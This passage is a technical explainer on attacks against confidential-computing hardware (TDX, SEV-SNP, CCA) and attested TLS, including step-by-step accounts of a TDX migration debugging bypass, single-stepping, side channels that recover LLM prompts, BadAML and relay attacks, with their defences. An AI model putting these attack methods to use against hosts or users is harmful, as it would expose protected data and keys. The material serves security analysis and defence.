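Chip makers could also put the memory in the same package as the processor, as NVIDIA already does with the main memory of its data-centre GPUs. With no socket for an interposer, an attacker would have to open the package and reach much finer connections. But server owners, who are used to adding hundreds of gigabytes of memory and replacing modules that fail, would have to choose the capacity when they bought the processor. Neither this design nor authenticated messages would make encryption random, so anyone who managed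 to observe the traffic could still look for repeated ciphertexts.

### Untested Arm chips

None of the four teams reported an attack on a processor with Arm CCA. This doesn't show that CCA is safer, since they tested Intel and AMD servers and customers can't yet start realms in the large public clouds.

Which physical attacks work against Arm realms will probably differ from chip to chip, because Arm leaves much of the memory protection to the chip maker. Even if each realm has its own key, repeated data within one realm could produce repeated ciphertext. A customer would need the maker of Cobalt 200 or Vera to say whether encryption is deterministic, whether the chip detects stale data and where it stores the granule protection table. If the table is in ordinary memory without a freshness check, a dropped write might leave a realm's memory marked as accessible to the host.

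CCA's two-part attestation may limit the damage from a stolen key, because a chip can keep the platform token key out of external memory. But if the Realm Management Monitor's key for realm tokens passed through deterministically encrypted memory, an attacker might extract it and sign false realm measurements for as long as verifiers accepted the matching platform token. Researchers would need to test this on a real chip, because the software models used in many CCA experiments don't reproduce the electrical connection between a processor and its memory.

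## Which software attacks can the host still mount?

An interposer attack requires someone to open the server, but the cloud firm's administrators can also attack a trust domain through software, using functions that any host needs to run virtual machines. The host controls when a trust domain runs and when it is interrupted. It allocates the domain's memory, shares the processor's caches with it and can read the processor's performance counters. It also describes the virtual hardware to the domain and configures the server's firmware before anything else starts.

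Intel and AMD normally fix flaws that let the host read or change private memory directly. They are less willing to deal with side channels, which leak information through timing or access patterns. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues point out in *TDXRay* that Intel excludes side channels in shared hardware from TDX's threat model and leaves application developers to contain them.

### Switching on debugging during a migration

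The host can read everything in a trust domain that has debugging on, so the TDX module must never turn debugging on in a domain that already holds private data. Google researchers found a way to make the module turn it on in such a domain. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes their review of version 1.5 of the module, which they carried out with Intel in mid-2025. That version introduced partitioning and live migration, which added 34,862 lines of code to version 1.0.

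The most serious flaw was in migration. The module on the destination server copies in the domain's settings and rejects any import that has debugging on. A malicious host could get around this check in four steps:

1. The host starts the import and floods the processor with interrupts, so the module pauses to let the host handle them.
2. During the pause, the host calls a different function, which sets up a new trust domain. It asks for debugging and includes one invalid setting.
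3. The module turns debugging on, then finds the invalid setting and returns an error without undoing the change.
4. The host resumes the import. The module has already checked the imported settings, so it doesn't check them again.

The host can then read the key that protects the migrating data and use it to decrypt the domain's memory. It doesn't need a second server, because it can start a migration from a machine to itself, leave the migration unfinished and export pages to read at any time.

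In SecurityWeek, Kovacs quotes the researchers as warning that a host can do this after attestation, when the secrets are already in memory. The regulator's attestation quote would correctly show that debugging was off at the time. But the attack works only if the domain's attributes allow migration, so a regulator that rejected such domains would have been safe from it.

This flaw scores 7.9 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's standard severity scale. The review found four others, scoring between 4.1 and 4.4, that leak parts of the module's own memory. In one, a malformed migration record makes a length calculation go below zero, and the module reads up to 8 KB too far. The other three involve speculative execution, in which a processor runs likely instructions before it has finished checking whether it should. Intel fixed all five in versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14, which are for different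 processors. Google found no evidence that anyone had used the flaws against its customers.

Microsoft researchers had already spent four months reviewing TDX with Intel. According to the report Intel published, they examined 29 attack vectors and concentrated on the features new in version 1.5, including live migration. Since Google's team still found a complete compromise in one of those features, there are probably more flaws to find. Google's review did not cover the quoting enclave, side channels that reveal memory accesses, or MCHECK, a program that checks the server's configuration before TDX starts. Google's researchers call MCHECK undocumented and complex, and they did not have its source code.

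### Running a trust domain one instruction at a time

A host can single-step a virtual machine by setting a timer to interrupt it after each instruction. This lets the host count instructions and inspect the caches after each one, although it doesn't reveal the data directly. If a signing program runs 40 instructions when a bit of its secret is 0 and 45 when the bit is 1, the host can work out the bit from the count.

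Wilke explains that TDX has a countermeasure combining a detection heuristic with a prevention mode. When the heuristic detects suspiciously frequent interruptions, the prevention mode runs the domain for a random number of extra instructions before the module returns control to the host. In October 2024, researchers at the University of Lübeck defeated both parts. Their attack, *TDXdown*, distorted the module's measure of elapsed time so that the heuristic didn't trigger. They also found that the prevention mode leaked the number of instructions.

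Intel's *TDXDown* (2024) treats the single-stepping countermeasure as an extra layer of defence, and describes the risk as one for cryptographic software that already has a weakness. Intel nevertheless improved the countermeasure, and version 1.5.06 of the module stopped every known single-stepping attack. *TDXploit* then bypassed the improved version. The attacker uses its own trust domain to work out the countermeasure's internal state and predict when the module will return control. Single-stepping succeeded more than 99.99 per cent of the time, a higher rate than with no countermeasure.

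Each step takes 3.7 milliseconds, so a million instructions take about an hour. That is fast enough to attack a signature, and the researchers tested the method on OpenSSL's signing code. If the regulator's trust domain signs all its verdicts with one key, the cloud firm could try to steal that key this way. Constant-time code is a good defence against this attack, although it did not stop TEE.fail.

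The host can also choose which interrupt to send. *HECKLER* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) shows that some interrupts can change a program's registers. On Linux, for example, interrupt 128 is an old way for a program to call the kernel, which puts its return value in a register. If the interrupt arrives while that register holds the result of a password check, the return value overwrites it, and a failed login can count as a success. Linux developers have since made the kernel reject this interrupt when it comes from the host.

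### Tracing memory accesses

The TDX module prevents the host from editing a trust domain's page tables, but the host sometimes has a good reason to make a page temporarily unavailable, for example during a migration. The module therefore offers functions that block and unblock memory. Hornetz and colleagues used them to list, in order, every 4 KB page that a program visited. They blocked a region and resumed the domain. When the program touched a page there, the processor stopped the domain and reported the address to the host. They recorded the address, unblocked only that page and continued.

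The host can learn more detail from the shared caches. If it tries to read a trust domain's private memory, it gets zeros, but the read takes a different amount of time if the domain has recently used that memory. The host can therefore tell which 64-byte line the program touched. The researchers also found ways to do this without a precise clock. In one, the host reads a performance counter that records how the processor handled the host's own access.

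They tested these methods on an old implementation of the AES cipher that looks up values in tables. OpenSSL disables it by default, but researchers often use it as a benchmark. The attack targeted part of the first byte of the key. With the performance counter, it succeeded in all 1,000 runs after 100 encryptions for each value tested, and took 170 milliseconds on average.

Performance counters leak more on AMD servers. A hypervisor can monitor 228 kinds of event inside a SEV-SNP virtual machine, such as the execution of particular types of instruction. Researchers read the counters after each instruction and worked out which way a program branched when the choice depended on a secret. AMD's Zen 5 processors can hide a guest's counters from the hypervisor.

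### Reading prompts as the model receives them

Before a language model processes text, a program converts it into numbered tokens. Many programs do this with a hash table, which divides the vocabulary into short lists. In an example from Hornetz and colleagues, the word "Hello" belongs to list 2,813. The program checks the first entry, "PAINT", then the second, "Hello", where it finds a match and stops. A host that traces memory accesses sees the program read the location of "PAINT" and then that of "Hello", and can conclude that the prompt contained "Hello".

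The host needs to know the vocabulary but not the weights. Tokenization normally happens on the CPU, so running the model on a protected GPU doesn't help. Hornetz and colleagues recovered 500 one-sentence questions from a trust domain on a Xeon 6 processor, each from a single trace, and used another language model to tidy up the results. They scored each one as

similarity = 1 − *d*/*L*

where *d* is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the recovered text into the original, and *L* is the length of the longer text. Two wrong characters in a 20-character prompt would give 90 per cent. The average was 91.5 per cent for Llama 3.2, with 287 perfect recoveries, and 94.2 per cent for Gemma 3, with 316.

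A second test used 500 invented personal profiles. The attack recovered the US Social Security number exactly in 90.8 per cent of cases with Llama 3.2 and 99.8 per cent with Gemma 3. It recovered complete credit card details in 79.2 and 93.6 per cent of cases, respectively. If the company's logs contained such data, the cloud firm could read much of it during the audit.

To mount this attack, the host must first find where the tokens are in physical memory, which took the researchers about six hours and thousands of prompts they chose themselves. The regulator's pipeline accepts only the company's logs, so the cloud firm would need another way to locate the tokens. The regulator could also use a tokenizer that makes the same memory accesses for any text. Hornetz and colleagues built one and considered its overhead acceptable.

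A second attack recovers text from the model's own computation. In many models, most neurons are inactive for any given token, and some serving software saves time by not reading their weights. The weights it reads therefore depend on the text. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) exploits this in PowerInfer, a program that runs models on a CPU. The host first watches the trust domain load the weights from disk, which shows where they go in memory. It then blocks access to the pages that contain the weights of 100 neurons in the first layer and records which of those neurons each token activates.

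Seventeen yes-or-no observations can in principle distinguish all 128,256 of Llama 3.2's tokens, because 2<sup>17</sup> is 131,072. Real neurons overlap in what they respond to, which is one reason to monitor 100 of them. The attacker runs a copy of the model and tries the most likely next tokens until one produces the recorded pattern. Jo and colleagues recovered both prompts and responses with BLEU scores above 0.95, where 1 is an exact match. Monitoring slowed the model by only 3.7 to 7.2 per cent.

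The attacker needs the weights, which the regulator keeps secret. But if the regulator had added a small private adapter to a public model, the attack would still work by watching 400 neurons. The simplest defence is to read all the weights every time, though this slows the model somewhat. The attack also depends on the model running on the CPU, so it does not directly threaten a model whose weights are in a GPU's memory.

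Other leaks have been studied less. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) uses cache traces to reconstruct the outputs of models running on local machines. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey from May, found no systematic study of TEE leaks through attention patterns, speculative decoding or a model's cache of results for earlier tokens. Weights and data on a confidential GPU may therefore still be at risk.

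Message lengths can also leak information, because common encryption methods hide a message's content but not its length. If the pipeline encrypted the word "yes" or "no" and sent it to the regulator, the cloud firm could tell which it was because "yes" is one byte longer. A system that streams a longer answer token by token reveals the length of each token in the same way. The regulator can easily fix this by padding every answer to the same length.

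### Code hidden in hardware tables

When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe its virtual hardware. The tables follow a standard called ACPI and can contain small programs, written in a bytecode called AML, that the guest's kernel runs to manage devices. *BadAML* describes an attack in which a malicious host puts its own AML program in these tables. When the guest's kernel runs the program, it changes the guest's private memory, which lets the host run any code inside the confidential VM.

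Memory encryption can't prevent this, because the processor treats the AML program as part of the guest. Attestation may not reveal it either. MRTD doesn't cover tables that arrive separately. Even if the firmware records them in RTMR0, the regulator still has to know what they should contain.

The attack doesn't depend on a particular processor or operating system, so Arm realms that accept ACPI tables from the host are probably vulnerable too. A sandbox that lets AML access only unencrypted shared memory prevents the attack. In tests for the *BadAML* presentation, the sandbox slowed each AML memory access by 14.7 per cent on Linux and 75.8 per cent on Windows. The overall slowdown was negligible because AML makes few memory accesses, mostly during start-up.

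In *Reproducing and mitigating BadAML*, Meyer (2026) repeated the attack against Contrast, a system for running software in confidential VMs, and then added a sandbox of this kind. In *ACPI*, Foing proposed a similar guard for the Linux kernel. The fix belongs in the guest, so the regulator and the company can check for it in the software they measure without waiting for Intel.

### How much is specific to AMD?

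SEV-SNP records who owns each page of memory in a Reverse Map Table. A separate security processor on the chip fills in the table when the server starts. The processor's writes travel over the Infinity Fabric, which connects the parts of the chip. The server's BIOS, which the host can modify, helps configure the routes.

In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that interferes with those routes. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that a malicious host could use it to read and write a confidential VM's memory and forge its attestation reports. AMD had released fixes for its main server processors in November and December 2025.

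Some of the same researchers published Mior in November 2026. The attack sends the security processor's traffic to a graphics card that the attacker controls. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains that the card can return the values the security processor expects, so start-up finishes without an error while part of the real table remains unprotected. The researchers then switched on debugging in a confidential VM and read and changed its memory, succeeding in all 1,000 attempts. They also copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious one, as DDRop does on TDX with an interposer. XCA's *Mior* (2026) calls the attack software-only, although it needs a device such as a graphics card, of which an AI server usually has several.

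Two other attacks from ETH Zurich follow a similar pattern. *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) attacks the Infinity Fabric again. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) describes how a host can make the security processor and the main processor cores work from different versions of the same memory.

StackWarp and SKYFALL exploit features of AMD's processor cores instead. StackWarp targets the stack engine, a circuit that tracks the address where a program stores its current working data. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues found in *StackWarp* that the host could use it to shift that address inside a confidential VM. The Hacker News (2026) reports that attackers could recover an RSA private key from one faulty signature, get past a password check and run code in the VM's kernel. AMD released microcode fixes in July and October 2025.

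In SKYFALL, the host makes a confidential VM fail to start after the processor has loaded some of the VM's saved state into a cache. The processor then skips its usual cleanup of this data. *SKYFALL* explains that the processor uses a short hash of each address to guess where data is in the cache, and that an attacker can choose an address with the same hash as the secret data's address. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key this way, but they had modified the VM to pause while the key was in the registers. The Hacker News adds that a real attacker could use single-stepping to reach the same point.

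The routing attacks depend on AMD's separate security processor and on a fabric that untrusted firmware can configure. Intel runs the TDX module on the main processor and checks the server's configuration before TDX starts. According to Wilke, one of these checks stops an attack that forged SEV-SNP reports by making two addresses refer to the same memory. But outsiders have not been able to review MCHECK, which does much of this checking, so it is only slightly reassuring that no one has published an equivalent of Mior for TDX.

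Both designs share other weaknesses. Any host that schedules a virtual machine can interrupt it, and any two programs that share a cache can affect each other's timing. Speculative execution has also leaked data on both companies' processors. Buying from Intel instead of AMD would protect the regulator from Mior but not from these problems.

### What the proofs of Arm's firmware cover

In 2022, researchers at Columbia University and Arm published machine-checked proofs that an early prototype of the CCA firmware keeps a realm's data confidential and intact whatever the host requests, even when several processors make requests at once. A proof of this kind would rule out a flaw like the one in TDX migration, where two functions that were each reasonable on their own became dangerous when combined.

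The proofs assume that the processor follows Arm's specification. They don't rule out leaks through caches or timing, or attacks like BadAML, which use malicious tables to target the guest rather than the firmware. They also predate device assignment and planes. TDX's most serious known firmware flaw came from a feature that Intel added after the first version, so a bug seems most likely in the newer parts of CCA.

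### From a patch to a rejected quote

The table gives one example for each kind of control and the state of its remedy in early December 2026.

| What the host controls | Example | Result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Single-stepping on TDX | Reveals keys in software that isn't constant-time | Intel's fix stopped the first methods but not TDXploit |
| Interrupts | Interrupt 128 on Linux | Bypasses a login | Update to the guest's kernel |
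| Page mappings | Blocking pages on TDX | Reveals prompts and responses | No general fix; software can hide its access pattern |
| Shared caches | Timing reads of private memory | Reveals keys and prompts | A full fix needs new hardware |
| Performance counters | Counting guest events on SEV-SNP | Reveals secret-dependent branches | Zen 5 can hide the counters |
| Hardware tables | BadAML | Runs code inside the guest | Sandbox in the guest |
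| Migration | Switching on debugging in TDX | Gives full access to memory | New TDX module |
| Firmware configuration | Mior | Gives full access and forges reports | Firmware from August; AMD planned a further update for December |

A patch helps the regulator only if the regulator can tell whether the cloud firm has installed it. When Intel fixes a component, it raises that component's security version number, which appears in the quote. Intel then begins TCB recovery, in which it publishes new lists that no longer rate the old version as up to date. If the fix changes the processor's firmware, the provisioning key changes too, and the cloud firm has to get a new certificate for that key from Intel.

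Intel supplied the repaired TDX modules between September and December 2025, but planned to start TCB recovery only after the flaws became public on 10 February 2026. Until recovery began, a quote from a server with the migration flaw could still pass as fully up to date. A verifier that had saved Intel's lists could keep accepting such quotes until the lists expired, and one that used Intel's 12-month-old lists might accept them until February 2027.

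This delay gives operators time to update their servers before customers reject them, but it also gives a dishonest operator time to exploit the flaw. The regulator audits only occasionally, so it can be strict. It should download Intel's newest lists for each audit and set its own minimum version for the TDX module as soon as a fix is available.

AMD uses a similar system. For Fabricked, its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the lowest firmware version numbers that a verifier should accept, such as 5 for the EPYC 9005 series. AMD released those versions at least four months before the researchers disclosed the attack. Mior was disclosed before the date AMD had planned for sending the platform update to server makers, and each maker then has to prepare its own BIOS.

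Requiring a minimum firmware version doesn't help if an attacker has the secret from which the signing keys are derived. On AMD's EPYC Milan processors, researchers used software alone to run their own code on the security processor and extract this root secret from the chip's fuses. An attacker with that secret can forge attestation reports for any firmware version. An update can't replace the secret, which is fixed in the hardware, so a cautious relying party would stop accepting Milan processors.

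If the regulator has kept the quotes from past audits, it can look up which module version each audit used and whether the domain allowed migration. It can then ask for the audits that were exposed to the migration flaw to be rerun, but it can't find out whether the cloud firm read the logs.

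## Does an attestation say which machine answered, and where it stands?

An Intel quote identifies a type of processor, its firmware and the software it loaded, but not the machine's owner or location. The certificate behind the quote contains numbers that identify the machine, but these help the regulator only if somebody it trusts has recorded who owns that machine.

A server in a basement can therefore produce the same evidence as one in a guarded data centre. For example, Google publishes the virtual firmware that starts its confidential VMs. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that anyone can run this firmware on their own TDX server and get a quote that looks just like one from Google's cloud. Location matters because the owner of a basement server can install an interposer undisturbed.

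### Evidence from one machine, a connection to another

The regulator would probably reach its trust domain using TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. When a browser connects to a website, a certificate shows that the server belongs to the right domain name. Attested TLS uses a quote to show what software the server is running. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that the attested versions they studied don't verify the server's identity. In what they call a diversion attack, an attacker can redirect a connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. This does little harm if the other TEE is sound, but an attacker who has broken one TEE anywhere can divert other people's connections to it.

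In a relay attack, a sound machine supplies the quote, but the encrypted connection ends at the attacker's machine. This is possible because of how TLS agrees on an encryption key. In a toy version with arithmetic modulo 101, the client picks a secret number, 8, and sends 2<sup>8</sup> = 54. The server picks 10 and sends 2<sup>10</sup> = 14. The client then calculates 14<sup>8</sup> and the server calculates 54<sup>10</sup>, and both get 84. Real TLS uses numbers so large that an eavesdropper can't work out the shared number.

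Anyone could have sent the 14, so the server also signs the exchange with a private key. The quote vouches for the matching public key. Suppose the cloud firm has managed to copy the private key out of the trust domain:

1. The regulator sends a nonce and the number 54. An unprotected server belonging to the cloud firm intercepts them.
2. The unprotected server forwards the nonce to the real trust domain.
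3. The trust domain returns a genuine quote that covers the nonce and its public key.
4. The unprotected server passes the quote to the regulator, along with a number of its own in place of the 14, and signs the exchange with the copied key.
5. The regulator finds that the quote is fresh, the measurements are right and the signature matches the public key in the quote. It sends its weights, encrypted with a shared number that the unprotected server also knows.

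### What the attacker must already have

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) summarises a formal analysis of attested TLS led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The analysis used ProVerif, a program that searches a protocol for attacks, and covered designs in which the server makes its quote during the handshake, the opening messages that set up a connection. It tested seven choices for the report data, and none prevented relay attacks. The choices were a nonce that TLS already sends, a separate attestation nonce, a value derived from the client's first message, the server's public key, and three combinations of these.

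What the attacker needs depends on what the quote covers. If it covers only the TLS nonce, intercepting the connection is enough, because the attacker can forward the nonce to a genuine machine and pass back the quote. This is the simplest case in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026). If the quote also covers the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key.

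The flaw's official record, CVE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026, CVE-2026-33697), lists three ways to get that key: physical access to the server, attacks on speculative execution, and side channels. It names one affected product, Cocos AI, and rates the attack as highly complex. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) was less careful. It did not mention that the attack requires a stolen key, and it linked the same record to products from Meta and Edgeless Systems.

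An attacker who can read a key from a trust domain may also be able to read the logs directly. For the relay attack, the attacker needs to extract only a 32-byte key instead of hundreds of gigabytes of weights. But Cocos AI generates a new key for every connection, so an attacker would have to extract it before the client timed out.

The researchers also note that an attacker might guess a key if the machine's random numbers are poor. One random-number instruction on AMD's Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while reporting success, though the researchers don't claim that this exposed any attested TLS product.

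Sardar and colleagues conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. CVE-2026-33697 scores 7.5 on the CVSS severity scale, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked, the attack on AMD's memory routing. This comparison is unconvincing because WireTap and TEE.fail have no score, and a relay attack on most of these products requires an attack of that kind to steal the key.

The regulator's check covers a nonce and a public key, the same combination that several of the vulnerable products use. But the regulator doesn't rely on TLS to protect its weights. It encrypts their decryption key with the public key in the quote, so a machine that only relays messages couldn't read the key or the weights. If the cloud firm had copied the matching private key, it could decrypt the weights with or without a relay.

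### How vendors and standards bodies responded

The researchers first disclosed the problem to a vendor in October 2025. The table lists the main responses they had recorded by September 2026, as well as the change to Contrast, Edgeless Systems' software for running programs in confidential VMs.

| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the flaw in February and published an advisory in March, with no patch available at the time |
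| Attested TLS project of the Confidential Computing Consortium | Its developers archived the code in July |
| Privasys | Moved to attestation after the handshake in September |
| Contrast | Published an advisory in July; version 1.16 can accept only listed machines |
| Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp | No fix recorded; the researchers still considered it and Contrast vulnerable |

Trail of Bits, a security firm, had reviewed Meta's system without formal methods and had not found the relay attack. Sardar and colleagues take this as an argument for using formal methods.

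In *TLS and TEEs*, written for Cocos AI, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina accept the analysis and plan to bind the quote to the handshake. They add that an attacker must both break the TEE's isolation and intercept the connection. In August, Cocos AI disclosed a more basic mistake. Its code for AMD machines could accept evidence whose report data was empty, so nothing tied that evidence to a nonce or a key.

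Contrast had a related weakness. According to OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), it accepted any valid report with the expected firmware and software, whichever machine had produced it. An attacker who could intercept traffic needed physical control of only one TEE machine to carry out a relay attack. Edgeless Systems' *The manifest* explains that users of version 1.16 can list the identifiers of the machines they accept, but an empty list still accepts every machine. Users have to read each identifier while physically at the machine, because an attacker could redirect a remote request to a different machine.

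Post-handshake attestation can stop the relay. The client and server first agree on their encryption keys, and the server then makes a quote that covers a value derived from them. A relaying machine has different keys with the client and the server, so the quote doesn't match the client's connection. The March analysis lists no known attacks on this method. The client has to withhold its secrets until it has checked the quote.

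*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that needs no changes to existing applications. The trust domain attests the number it sends during key agreement (14 in the toy example), and the paper's software blocks outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. An attacker who substituted another number would fail the check, and one who forwarded the 14 wouldn't know the shared number.

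The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, has a working group, SEAT, on the problem. Sardar (2026) describes it as the first IETF group whose charter requires formal analysis. One vulnerable draft was withdrawn by its authors in July. A successor adds attestation after the handshake but keeps the earlier kind, which Sardar and colleagues consider unnecessary complexity. Sardar co-wrote a rival proposal, as disclosed in an email about the relay attacks (Sardar, 2026), and so isn't a neutral judge of this one.

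*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) recommends checking the attestation first and then giving the enclave a secret that it uses to authenticate its connections. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells this approach. The regulator already does something similar by releasing its keys only after checking the quote. The approach doesn't solve the basement problem, because a machine with a forged quote would receive the secret too.

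### Joining Intel's evidence to the operator's

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) combines Intel's evidence with evidence from the data-centre operator. The operator's part comes from a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that records which software a server started and signs the record. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, written by the protocol's designers, describes one version for a cloud VM and another for a physical server that one customer rents. On a rented server, it has four steps:

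1. The server starts with an Intel feature that measures its early firmware, the host operating system and the software for a virtual TPM. The physical TPM stores these measurements.
2. The TPM generates a signing key and locks it to the measurements, so the key works only while the approved host software is running. The operator certifies that the TPM is one of its own.
3. The trust domain includes a hash of the TPM's public key in its quote.
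4. The regulator sends a nonce and receives a quote from the trust domain and a signed record from the TPM. It checks both signatures and certificate chains, confirms that the quote names the right TPM key, and compares the measurements that appear in both.

Suppose a dishonest operator runs the trust domain in a basement and forwards the TPM requests to a real cloud server. The quote from the basement machine identifies one TPM key, but a different key signs the TPM's record, so the regulator rejects the pair. A time limit on replies also helps to detect forwarding over a long distance.

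DCEA also measures the hypervisor, so the regulator could reject a server that started with a hypervisor modified for side-channel attacks. Like any start-up measurement, this measurement wouldn't reveal a later takeover.

The designers have built a prototype on Google Cloud. Wider use depends on operators giving customers access to the TPM and supporting the measured start-up. Flashbots suggests some may refuse because this adds work and could expose details of their systems.

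### An operator's signature on a server's identity

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is simpler. It uses a permanent identifier for each processor and a resettable identifier, the PIID, for the whole server. The operator records the permanent identifiers of the processors it buys. When a server first starts, it generates its PIID, and a document signed by Intel shows which processors are in that server. The operator checks those processors against its inventory and signs a statement that it owns the server with that PIID.

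The certificate behind each quote contains the PIID, so the regulator can check that it matches the one in the operator's statement. This would block the easiest use of TEE.fail, which is to forge quotes with a key extracted from a second-hand server. The certificate for that key would contain the PIID of a server that no trusted operator had endorsed, and the forger couldn't substitute another PIID because Intel signs the certificate. They would need a key from an endorsed server, which is much harder for an outsider to obtain.

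An operator should reset a server before selling it, so that the server gets a new PIID and the old endorsement no longer applies. If a thief takes the server without resetting it, the endorsement remains usable until it expires or the operator revokes it. A dishonest operator could also hand an endorsed server to an accomplice. Unlike DCEA, POE provides no information about the host software.

Intel has published the design for operator endorsements, but *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the tools had not shipped by about mid-2026. Operators would have to distribute their endorsements separately from the attestation quotes. Intel has described a later version that puts the endorsement inside the quote, which gives operators a reason to wait. AMD had announced no equivalent.

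*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes endorsements that would work across TEEs from different makers. It argues that they would also prevent relay attacks, because a trustworthy organisation would keep out anyone who wanted to steal keys through physical access. This argument is reasonable for interposers, but an endorsement wouldn't stop a host from stealing a key through a software side channel.

### Witnesses instead of the operator

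Some operators can't or won't sign endorsements. Proof of Cloud, an alliance whose supporters include Phala, Secret Network and Nillion, instead uses human witnesses to verify that a particular provider controls a particular processor. Others can then submit a quote through the project's website to check whether it comes from a verified machine.

The lowest of the plan's three levels uses witnesses, the next would use DCEA's link to the TPM, and the highest would use continuous monitoring. Only the witness level was working in mid-2026, and its planned public hardware register had no search interface. Checking every processor in person would also be impractical for a large cloud.

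Needing a visit is less of a problem for a single audit, because the regulator's pipeline might run on one server. Witnesses chosen by neither the company nor the cloud firm would give the regulator independent evidence. But a visit shows only where the machine was that day.

### What Azure, Google Cloud and AWS endorse

The table compares the three largest clouds as *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes them. The detail about Google's virtual TPM comes from Flashbots.

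| | Azure | Google Cloud | AWS Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it isolates the workload | TDX or SEV-SNP, with a Microsoft layer inside the VM | TDX or SEV-SNP | Amazon's own hypervisor |
| What the operator signs | A certificate for the virtual TPM's key | A certificate for the virtual TPM, but nothing that ties a TDX or SEV-SNP quote to Google's premises | The attestation itself |
| Main obstacle to independent checking | Customers can't match the running Microsoft layer to its published source | Google doesn't publish the source of its virtual firmware | Amazon controls both the isolation and the signature |

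Azure's certificate shows that a VM is running in Azure, while Google's TDX quotes don't show that a VM is running in Google's cloud. But the Azure customer has to trust Microsoft's layer inside the VM. Microsoft has published the layer's source code, but outsiders can't rebuild it and get a matching measurement.

Google's certificate for the virtual TPM includes the VM's instance number and project, which gives a customer some evidence of where the VM is. Google also signs tokens for Confidential Space, a service that runs customers' programs in containers (packages that hold a program and the files it needs) but doesn't let customers supply a whole VM. In the first half of 2026, Google was reportedly working on a way to link TDX quotes to particular VMs. Google's standard Intel quotes already contain a PIID, so it could adopt POE with relatively little work.

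Nitro is the easiest to check because one signature covers both the software measurements and the fact that Amazon ran the software. However, a dishonest Amazon could defeat this check without help from a chip maker.

For an audit in December 2026, Azure offers the regulator both TDX and an operator's endorsement. The endorsement would be useful if the cloud firm were a smaller company renting its machines from Azure, because the firm's staff couldn't open the servers. If the cloud firm were Microsoft itself, the endorsement would come from the company under suspicion.

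### The operator becomes a trusted party

All these repairs require the regulator to trust whoever vouches for the building. Flashbots argues that this trust isn't new, because Intel and AMD always assumed that somebody would physically protect the servers. An endorsement names that party, so customers can decide whether to rely on it and can hold it responsible. They trust the operator to guard the hardware and issue honest certificates, but don't have to let its administrators read their data.

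That fairly describes what remains, but it falls short of not having to trust the cloud. One reader of *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* asked whether its message was that TEEs don't work and everyone should trust the large clouds. Its author replied that guarded data centres close the gap in physical security but concentrate trust in a few companies, and acknowledged that governments could still pressure those companies.

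Blockchain networks have made a similar compromise. According to the same account, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could run a machine or began to afterwards. Secret Network, for example, lets machines on Azure join automatically but requires approval for others.

This compromise is riskier for the regulator than for a customer who only fears outsiders, because the regulator distrusts the cloud firm and so can't rely on its endorsement. The regulator should therefore ask for a server in a data centre that the cloud firm doesn't own, with an endorsement from the owner. To attach an interposer, the cloud firm would then need the owner's help or a way past the owner's guards.

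If no independent owner is available, the regulator could send an inspector to read the server's PIID on site, then accept quotes only from that server. The inspector would also have to check the server for an interposer, seal the server, and return after the audit to examine the seals.

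## What can be wrong with an analysis that passes every check?

If the inspector finds the seals intact, the chip makers are honest and the proof system has no bugs, the regulator knows that a particular program, using particular weights, produced the verdict "no violation" from a particular set of logs. The regulator still doesn't know whether the program does what its developers intended or whether the logs are genuine. The model may have misclassified the logs, or the cloud firm may have run the audit several times and kept the verdict it liked.

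### Settings that load after the measurement

WhatsApp's Private Processing service summarises users' messages inside confidential VMs so that Meta, which owns WhatsApp, can't read them. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes Trail of Bits' pre-launch review of the service. Six consultants with full access to the source code found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity.

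One of the eight concerned environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. The VM loaded them from a configuration file after the hardware had taken its measurement. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD makes a program load an extra library. A malicious employee could have used it to load a library that copied every message, without changing the attestation. The VM now accepts only variables on a fixed list, and their values must be short and can't contain the slashes used in file paths.

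The host could also supply malicious hardware tables, as in BadAML, and the VMs sent data to GPUs without checking the GPUs' attestation. Meta fixed both problems. The phone app that checked the evidence also had flaws. For instance, it accepted software registered in an unmonitored test log, where an employee could have registered a malicious version.

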